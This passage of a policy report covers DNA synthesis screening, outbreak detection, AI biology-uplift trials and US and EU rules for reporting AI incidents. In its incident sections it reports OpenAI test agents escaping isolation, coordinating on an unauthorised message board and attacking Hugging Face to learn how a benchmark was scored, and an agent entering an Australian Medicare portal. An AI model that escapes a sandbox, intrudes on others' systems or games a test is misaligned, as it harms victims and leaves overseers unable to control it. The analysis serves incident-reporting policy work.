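Biologists routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Writing from inside one such company, Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the supplier compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

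Companies that sell synthetic nucleic acids began screening orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the first screening software to the mid-2000s. US government guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends that suppliers verify who receives sequences of concern and keep records. But screening costs money and delays orders, and Gammack complains that a company may win customers by skipping it, though he gives no figures for the cost.

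The United States made screening partly compulsory on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software and test both it and the suppliers with simulated attacks. The rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

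The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later president could revise it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes three biosecurity experts who welcome the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money for its new duties. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will now screen every customer. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules leave out benchtop machines already in use. Manufacturers are encouraged but not required to buy these back.

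Congress could close the main gap. The Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a House bill on the same subject, introduced on 31 August, as still in committee. Supporters include large American suppliers, which would no longer have to compete with companies that do not screen, and the scientists, technologists and former White House officials who called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

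Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. American rules may have effects abroad before other governments act. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

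*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If 80% screened and 90% of those identified dangerous sequences correctly, 72% of suppliers would have a working check. That would be a large improvement, but more than a quarter would still lack one.

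Gammack warns that screening orders against known threats becomes less reliable as AI designs sequences that look less like anything in nature. Screening software therefore has to keep improving, and society also needs defences that do not depend on recognising the threat.

### Detecting outbreaks early

The OpenAI Foundation favours *pathogen-agnostic* measures, Zaremba's term for defences that work against any pathogen. A government that stockpiled a vaccine for each pathogen on a list would have no protection against a pathogen not on the list.

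Most sewage monitoring programmes test samples for particular pathogens. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before doctors had diagnosed any case of paralysis, and the health service offered a booster to every child in the city aged one to nine. But such tests detect only the pathogens they are designed to find. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so scientists can look for unexpected organisms or for an unfamiliar sequence that becomes more common each week.

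If infections double every four days, an outbreak detected 12 days earlier is an eighth of the size when the response begins. A pathogen contributes only a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage, so laboratories have to sequence a great deal of it to find an outbreak while it is small. They also have to decide whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous, since sewage is full of harmless, uncatalogued microbes. AI may help with this. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* mentions a startup, Radical Numerics, which says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection.

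Targeted monitoring is common, but metagenomic monitoring is still rare. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention started a national sewage monitoring programme in 2020. NPR reported in 2025 that the programme cost about $125 million a year and that the administration had proposed cutting this to about $25 million. England ended its sewage monitoring for COVID-19 in March 2022. Such programmes are easy to cut because in most years they find nothing alarming.

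### Protective equipment and cleaner indoor air

Respirators and clean air work against almost any pathogen that spreads through the air, including those scientists have not yet identified. A respirator is a close-fitting mask that filters the wearer's air. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or inactivate germs throughout a room's air without requiring occupants to do anything.

These measures reduce the *reproduction number*, *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows while *R* is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Suppose *R* is 2, cleaner air prevents 30% of transmissions, and respirators prevent 40% of the rest. *R* falls to 2 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.84. Starting from 100 infections, the difference after ten rounds of transmission is enormous:

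| Protection | *R* | New infections in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 102,400 |
| Cleaner air | 1.4 | About 2,900 |
| Respirators | 1.2 | About 620 |
| Both | 0.84 | About 17 |

The percentages are invented, and real effects are hard to measure. Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a tuberculosis ward in Lima to groups of guinea pigs. About 35% of the animals that breathed untreated air became infected, compared with 9.5% when ultraviolet lamps were on in the ward. This is good evidence for one disease in one building, but people catch infections in many places. Abaluck and colleagues (2022) promoted surgical and cloth masks in villages in Bangladesh. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, but confirmed infections with symptoms fell by only about 9%. Most people still went without a mask, and these masks protect less well than respirators.

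The American national stockpile was also short of supplies when COVID-19 arrived. It held about 12 million N95 respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion. The engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols in buildings in 2023, but like the early electrical codes, it binds nobody until a government or building owner adopts it. Zaremba's case for these measures contains no estimates of their cost or effect. Cleaner air would, however, reduce colds and influenza every winter, so owners have a reason to pay for it even without an attack.

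### Vaccines and treatments

Scientists can already design some vaccines quickly. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence was published. Trials and manufacturing took most of this time, even though the American government had committed about $18 billion to its vaccine programme by late 2020. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

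The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to cut development time to 100 days. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Rosalind Biodefense to Expand AI Use in Pandemic Preparedness* describes this as the time from identifying a threat to having a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacturing. AI could help scientists choose what to test and analyse the results, but it would not make people's immune systems respond faster. Much of the time saved would have to come from preparation, such as testing vaccines against related viruses in advance and keeping factories ready.

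A vaccine is usually specific to one pathogen, but the techniques behind the COVID-19 vaccines can be adapted to many viruses by changing the genetic instructions in the vaccine. Scientists would still have to identify a new pathogen and test the adapted vaccine, so people would depend on respirators and clean air in the meantime.

### How much AI raises the risk

By 2025, AI models answered biology questions better than most experts. *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 to find out whether this ability would help a beginner in a real laboratory.

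*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group could use only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, with goals but no instructions. Three of their five tasks formed a core series that simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a type of virus not known to cause disease.

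Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost identical, so the result does not suggest that AI made people perform worse. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that when so few people succeed, one or two lucky participants can greatly change the comparison.

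Other measures slightly favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining data from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a considerable help). They ran this combined analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, which they had registered beforehand.

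The trial was also too small for tasks this difficult. Its designers had assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. The trial gives good reason to doubt that mid-2025 models turned beginners into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would matter if millions of people had access.

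A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), reached a very different result on computer-based tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

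One explanation for the gap is *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing or watching. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Another possible explanation is that the models made mistakes, including recommending the wrong materials. A later analysis of participants' transcripts by RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Better answers from newer models will not quickly give people practical skill, but if bad advice held the participants back, a more accurate model could help them considerably.

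The laboratory trial therefore can't show what the models of late 2026 would do, and no one appears to have published a comparable trial with them. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. The work was easier in some ways than it would be for a real attacker, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials. It was harder in other ways, because they worked alone, had only eight weeks and could not study between sessions. The trial also tested beginners, so it doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist or a well-funded group.

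Developers' own tests address this more directly, although outsiders cannot check most of the details. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI has treated models as highly capable in biology since July 2025. These findings justify preparation, but they do not establish the probability of an attack, which also depends on how many people want to carry one out and whether they can get what they need.

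### Rosalind Biodefense

In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme, launched the next month, to use the model for defence. OpenAI pays for vetted developers to build tools with the model for screening, early detection, epidemic modelling and similar work. It separately gives access to selected government bodies in the United States and allied countries, following the trusted-access approach it uses in cybersecurity.

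OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites proposals for new and existing tools. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments*, Fourth Eon and SecureDNA already use the model, GPT-Rosalind, for DNA screening. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory combines AI with supercomputing and laboratory tests to evaluate possible treatments. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind to sort through altered enzymes for treatments and for studying emerging threats. CEPI has access to the model for its 100-day vaccine effort, including work on an Ebola outbreak that was under way when the programme began.

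OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan from 4 June 2026, places the programme in a broader strategy. The company promises to expand trusted access, speed up work on vaccines and treatments, support early-warning systems, strengthen diagnosis and response, and measure both risks and benefits. It prohibits the use of GPT-Rosalind for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more transmissible or harmful.

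OpenAI acknowledges that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, factories and public trust. But, like the Daybreak commitment, the programme mainly offers a model and help with using it, not money for sequencing machines or respirators. In its plan, OpenAI asks governments to fund validation and manufacturing but sets no targets for either. It also says its work should be judged by outcomes such as earlier warning and faster response, which is a better test than the number of organisations with access.

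### Whether stronger biological AI widens the threat

Critics can object that a model good enough to help design treatments may also help design weapons, so money spent on improving it adds to the danger the spending is meant to reduce. A thief could copy the model, a competitor could reproduce it without the same controls, or a vetted user could misuse it. Membership of a trusted institution is not enough to rule out misuse. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, although he died before he could stand trial and a scientific panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish the source.

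OpenAI replies that these capabilities will spread anyway, and that defenders should build protection before less responsible people obtain them. This is a good argument for giving defenders access to existing models, but a much weaker one for developing stronger models, because a leading developer helps determine how soon others can follow. Attackers also benefit sooner than defenders, who must still put a treatment designed with AI through trials and manufacturing before it protects anyone.

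The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* distinguishes the risks of general language models from those of specialised biological models. General models may help less skilled people understand and plan laboratory work, while specialised models may help experts design something new. The 2025 trial offers little reassurance about experts, because its participants lacked the skills that experts already have.

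The objection therefore applies strongly to work that improves a model's general ability to design biological agents. It applies less to narrow tools that recognise dangerous DNA orders or unusual sequences in sewage, though these also need controls because they reveal what defenders can detect. It hardly applies to respirators, cleaner air and vaccine factories, which would be the safest use of additional money and would also protect people from natural outbreaks.

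## Reporting and investigating AI incidents

A hospital or power company defending itself against AI-related harm mostly sees its own failures. A reporting system lets it learn from failures elsewhere, and helps governments notice when several small events share a cause. California and the European Union already require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. Two events in the summer of 2026, both involving OpenAI's models, show how much these rules leave out.

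### Incidents, near misses and hazards

In the broad sense, an *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. If people escape harm only through luck or a last-minute intervention, the event is a *near miss*. A *hazard* is anything that could plausibly lead to harm, even if nothing has happened yet.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to recommend drug doses, and the software sometimes confuses micrograms with milligrams. That fault is a hazard. If the software recommends a dose a thousand times too high and a nurse notices in time, the hospital has had a near miss. If the nurse doesn't notice, the patient suffers harm.

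The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines incidents more narrowly. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) classes an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm, and as a hazard if the harm is potential. The nurse's catch would therefore be a hazard, like the software fault behind it. Harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD also has categories for serious hazards, serious incidents and "AI disasters", which disrupt a whole community and may exceed its ability to cope.

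The reporting threshold determines which events a regulator learns about. If hospitals have to report only injuries, a hospital where a nurse catches a wrong dose recommended by software doesn't have to report it, and a busier nurse at the next hospital to use the software may miss the same error. If hospitals have to report every hazard, the regulator will receive a long list of software bugs. Legislators often prefer a threshold of actual harm because it is easier to prove than potential harm. But whether a wrong dose must be reported then depends on whether the nurse on duty happens to catch it.

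### What a reporting system does

Someone has to detect an AI incident before anyone can report or investigate it. Developers can monitor their own models, but a victim, a user or a company that hosts the model may notice the incident first. AI incidents are easy to miss because the software often seems to be working normally. For example, a hospital might blame a nurse for an overdose that an AI system caused.

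Whoever detects an incident has to notify someone who can act. A short reporting deadline gives other potential victims more time to protect themselves, but early reports contain more mistakes. One solution is to require a brief report quickly and allow corrections later.

The recipient of an incident report grades the event's severity to decide how many people should work on it and who else needs to know. Governments have little guidance when an event crosses borders. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when a country should take an AI incident to international partners. It proposes shared criteria that would leave each country free to respond under its own laws.

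Investigators need the logs, the exact version of the model, its instructions and a list of the tools it could use. As with pilot error in a plane crash, a finding that the model made a mistake explains little. In the hospital's case, investigators would want to know why the software confused the units and why nothing blocked an impossible dose.

Finally, the lessons have to reach people who can use them, which is easier when reports share a common format. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers one with 29 criteria. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries and identifies seven choices that designers have to make, including the system's goal, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. The goal affects most of the other choices. For example,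 a regulator needs names to punish violations, but a body collecting reports of near misses will learn more if it promises to remove names.

### How aviation learns from failure

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach instruction and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

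The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now send in roughly 100,000 reports a year.

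Accidents go through a separate, compulsory system. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately, and flight recorders preserve evidence that a crash would otherwise destroy. The board is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. International rules require the country where the accident happened to promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built. Under the same rules, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. American law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can hear the underlying facts.

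The system still depends on regulators acting on what they learn. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the design could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The aircraft kept flying, and a second crash killed 157 people the following March.

AI developers could copy much of how aviation investigates accidents. Their logs can serve as flight recorders, though the developer controls the logs and may be at fault. Investigators of AI incidents have one advantage over crash investigators, because they can run the same model thousands of times under the same conditions to see how often it fails. To do this, they need access to the exact version involved, which the developer may have replaced within months. AI incidents are also harder to detect than airliner crashes, because an AI agent can enter a computer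 system without anybody noticing for weeks.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois modelled its law largely on the other two but added independent audits.

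All three states require reports of "critical safety incidents", which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define in the same four ways:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
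3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

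Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. Article 73 covers incident reporting for high-risk AI systems, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025).

| Rule | Reportable events | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Does internal testing count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
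| California SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Yes, except for the deception tests described above |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same four | The same developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after a determination or a reasonable belief | As in California |
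| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | The same four | The same developers | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | As in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents, such as deaths or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights or property | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Not specified |
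| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Providers that signed the code | The same authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes |

The three states also set a 24-hour deadline for telling a suitable authority, such as the police, if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The states' definitions omit some events that most people would expect companies to report to a government. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, none of the three laws would require the developer to report the theft alone. California's whistleblower rules use a slightly broader definition that includes stolen weights that lead to property damage, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. That definition helps determine which employees the rules protect, but it does not add to what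 the company must report.

An earlier text of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, set a broader reporting duty. It covered stolen weights, critical failures of controls, and a model acting autonomously without a user's request. Companies had to report these incidents if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred yet. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators also wanted companies to report threats they believed to be imminent. The final law kept the earlier version's 72-hour deadline but adopted California's narrower definition.

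The European code is stricter in several ways. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that reasonable suspicion of the model's involvement is enough to require a report. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the obligations apply throughout a model's life, so an event before release can count. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* says the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, so a developer has some room to decide that a breach was not serious.

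### The Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, when they found a way out to the internet.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
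| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, publish reports |

OpenAI announced its responsibility a day after finding out, well within the shortest deadline that could have applied. But the company took a week after the attack ended to find out, and the victim disclosed the attack first. A reporting deadline doesn't shorten this delay. It starts only when the developer discovers the incident or has reason to believe it happened, so a developer that rarely checks its logs will have to report few incidents.

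Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force, and it probably did not require a report. The event was a cyberattack by an AI system without meaningful human oversight, which is the kind of conduct SB 53 describes. But accounts of the breach mention no deaths or injuries and no damage close to $1 billion. The second definition could be read to cover any harm from a risk that might have become catastrophic, although the more natural reading requires an actual catastrophe.

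The fourth definition comes closer to fitting the event. The models got around OpenAI's controls, and the test measured hacking, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply. OpenAI could still argue that exploiting a technical weakness isn't deception. New York and Illinois will use the same definitions, so the same doubt would have arisen under their laws. New York's original bill would have fitted the event much better, since a critical control failed and the agents acted without a user's request.

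The European code, which OpenAI has signed, is the strongest basis for arguing that OpenAI had to report the attack. A cyberattack on a company that hosts much of the world's open-weight AI is plausibly a serious cybersecurity breach, and the code covers events that happen before a model is released. OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report it. However, OpenAI could have disputed that the breach was serious, and the EU could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

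The independent investigation revealed much more than any of the state laws would have required. In August METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. These findings are useful to any company that tests many agents at once. California's report form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement", and whether the incident involved internal use, so a developer could fill it in correctly without mentioning the message board.

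People also disagree about what kind of event it was. Many news outlets wrote that the models had "gone rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected this description in remarks quoted by Common Dreams. She argued that people who use it mistake a faulty reward function for autonomy, when the system was doing a task it had been "directed and given access to do". She added that few people understand the limits of isolated test environments. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute agreed that the models were trying to do well on a test, but stressed that no human had misused them and that "the AI itself was the attacker".

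Both descriptions fit the facts. OpenAI chose the task, reduced the models' refusals and set up the isolation that failed, while the models attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. Khlaaf's account draws attention to the design of tests, and Wildeford's to what governments can see inside AI companies. An investigation should examine both. A good report form would cover what the developer instructed the model to do, what access the developer gave it and what the model did, without requiring anyone to decide first whether the model was "rogue".

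### The Medicare portal

The second case raises more doubts about notification. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the access. Depending on when in August it found out, it waited 10 to 40 days.

Access to a health portal does not by itself meet any of the American definitions. It would have to lead to death, injury or catastrophic damage, or involve deception of OpenAI. Under the European code it might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, but it is doubtful whether European rules cover an intrusion in Australia. If one assumes that both events were reportable, the deadlines would have been:

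| Rule | Hugging Face, known on 20 July | Medicare, known at some point in August |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, had they been in force | 23 July | Between 4 August and 3 September |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July | Between 6 August and 5 September |
| California | 4 August | Between 16 August and 15 September |
| What OpenAI did | Public statement on 21 July | Told the Australian government on 10 September |

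OpenAI would therefore have missed a 72-hour or five-day deadline in the Medicare case, whatever the exact date. It might have met California's.

Even a prompt report to California might not have helped Australia. SB 53 lets the state pass reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments or victims. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) is more flexible because it lets the new office send reports to "other governmental entities". None of the three states requires the developer to tell the organisation its model broke into.

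Ordinary data-breach laws have the opposite weakness. In Australia, an organisation that holds personal information must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause serious harm. If the agent had exposed patients' records, that duty would have fallen on the Australian body running the portal, which could not report an intrusion it had not noticed. Requiring the developer to tell the victim as soon as it reasonably believes an intrusion has occurred would close this gap. It would also let the victim preserve its logs before they are routinely deleted.

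### Common severity levels

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that the United States lead an effort to set international technical standards for frontier AI. NDTV Profit reports that these could include common severity levels and reporting thresholds for incidents. OpenAI argued that countries find it harder to compare risks and respond to cross-border threats when they define incidents differently. It suggested working through existing networks that include Britain, India and Japan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had cited global aviation safety rules as a model in an op-ed on 1 July, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

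OpenAI's standards would not automatically create licences or require approval before a model's release. This may make them easier for governments to accept, but it also means that a high severity rating would have no fixed consequence. The reported proposal does not define the levels either. An invented scale shows what they would have to settle:

| Level | Event | Who must know, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
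| 1 | A control fails, but the effects stay inside the developer's systems | Regulator, in a quarterly summary |
| 2 | A model acts without permission on someone else's systems, with little harm | Victim and regulator, within three days |
| 3 | Serious harm, or a near miss that could easily have caused it | The same, plus other developers and affected governments, within one day |
| 4 | Deaths, or the loss of an essential service | All participating governments, immediately |

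On this scale the Medicare access would be at least level 2, so OpenAI would have had to tell the Australian body running the portal by early September. The Hugging Face breach could be level 2 based on the damage it did, or level 3 based on the damage hundreds of cooperating agents might have done. A useful scale would rate actual and potential harm separately, because a rating based only on actual harm would treat the most informative near misses as minor.

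Nuclear regulators have used a seven-level international scale since 1990, but early ratings can be unreliable. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4, then raised it to 5 within about a week and to 7 after a month. A scale for AI incidents would need to allow similar revisions, and the first notification should not have to wait for a confident rating.

Developers benefit from high reporting thresholds, since reports can bring investigations and bad publicity. In a separate statement, OpenAI says it will work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Such standards could produce common definitions sooner than a treaty would, but victims and independent investigators should have a say in setting the thresholds.

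### Objections to reporting

Lawyers may advise a developer to say as little as possible, because a report could help someone sue it. California's form makes this worse by asking the company to explain why the event meets the legal definition of a critical safety incident. Aviation rules address the problem by keeping the safety board's conclusions out of damages cases and waiving some penalties for people who report their own mistakes. They stop short of complete immunity, which would go too far because a company could escape responsibility for recklessness by reporting it. AI laws could protect prompt reports of near misses in a similar way.

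Penalties for failing to report an incident may also be too small. In Illinois the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a company thought it had a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty for a first violation would be at most $100,000, much less than the cost of delaying a major model by a few days. Concern for their reputation and fear of whistleblowers may influence companies more than the fine. A developer may also never learn of an incident, especially if a customer runs its open-weight model on private hardware.

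Members of the public can report incidents in all three states, which gives victims such as Hugging Face another way to alert the authorities. But the agencies must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public. This priority looks mistaken, given that a victim disclosed the July attack before the developer did.

Secrecy limits what others can learn from incident reports. All three states exempt the reports from public-records laws and plan to publish only anonymised, aggregated information. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 under Section 22757.13 of its Business and Professions Code. Very few companies train frontier models, so if only one reports an incident, even an anonymised description might identify it, and a summary vague enough to prevent that may be too vague to learn from.

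There are good reasons to withhold details of how a model escaped, since attackers could use them, but the lessons can often be shared without those details. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities agreed on by experts from 13 countries, observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and it lists shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents as a priority (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). A regulator could tell other developers within days that agents had used a shared message board to coordinate, and publish the technical route only after everyone had closed it. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) leaves New York room to improve on the basic form by letting the new office consider requiring further information after an incident.

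Broader reporting duties could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. Suppose a developer's customers run 10 million agent tasks a day and its monitoring flags one in 10,000, or 1,000 a day, most of them probably harmless. If each flag took an official half an hour to read, the regulator would need more than 60 people for this one company. This is a strong argument against requiring developers to report every hazard, but a weak one for keeping the current thresholds, which even the Hugging Face breach may not have met.

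Copying aviation's two-part system could improve AI incident reporting. Reporting could be compulsory for serious harm, stolen model weights and unauthorised intrusions into other organisations' systems, all of which should be rare enough for officials to examine individually. Developers and their employees could report other near misses confidentially to a body with no power to punish them. That body would need staff who understand AI models well enough to recognise patterns in the reports, and it could publish what it learned without naming the companies involved.

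## Containing an incident and keeping essential services running

During an AI incident, somebody has to stop the AI system or the attacker. Hospitals, banks and water companies have to keep working in the meantime, and restore whatever broke afterwards. These tasks can conflict, since shutting down a network to stop an AI agent may also disrupt every hospital that relies on that network. Different organisations are responsible for the three tasks, and no single organisation has authority over all of them.

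### Who can act, and with what power

| Who | Stopping the system or attack | Keeping services going | Restoring them | Source of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Shuts down its own model or cuts off a customer | Offers an older model | Releases a repaired model | Ownership and contracts |
| Cloud provider | Suspends a customer's machines | Moves other customers to unaffected data centres | Restarts machines from clean copies | Terms of service |
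| Network operator | Blocks traffic | Gives emergency traffic priority | Reconnects in stages | Contracts, licences and government orders |
| Hospital, bank or utility | Disconnects its own systems | Switches to a fallback | Checks its records and restarts | Control of its own premises |
| Government | Orders others to act | Supplies staff, fuel and food | Decides which services come first | Emergency and sector laws |

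Governments' powers to contain an AI incident have gaps. The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses, but a recall does not reach downloaded copies. In the United States, a wartime law lets the president close wire communications after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Congress wrote it with telephones and telegraphs in mind, and an AI system out of control is not obviously a threat of war. The Secretary of Energy can order emergency measures on the electricity grid after a malicious electronic attack, but this power might not cover an accident caused by AI systems interacting.

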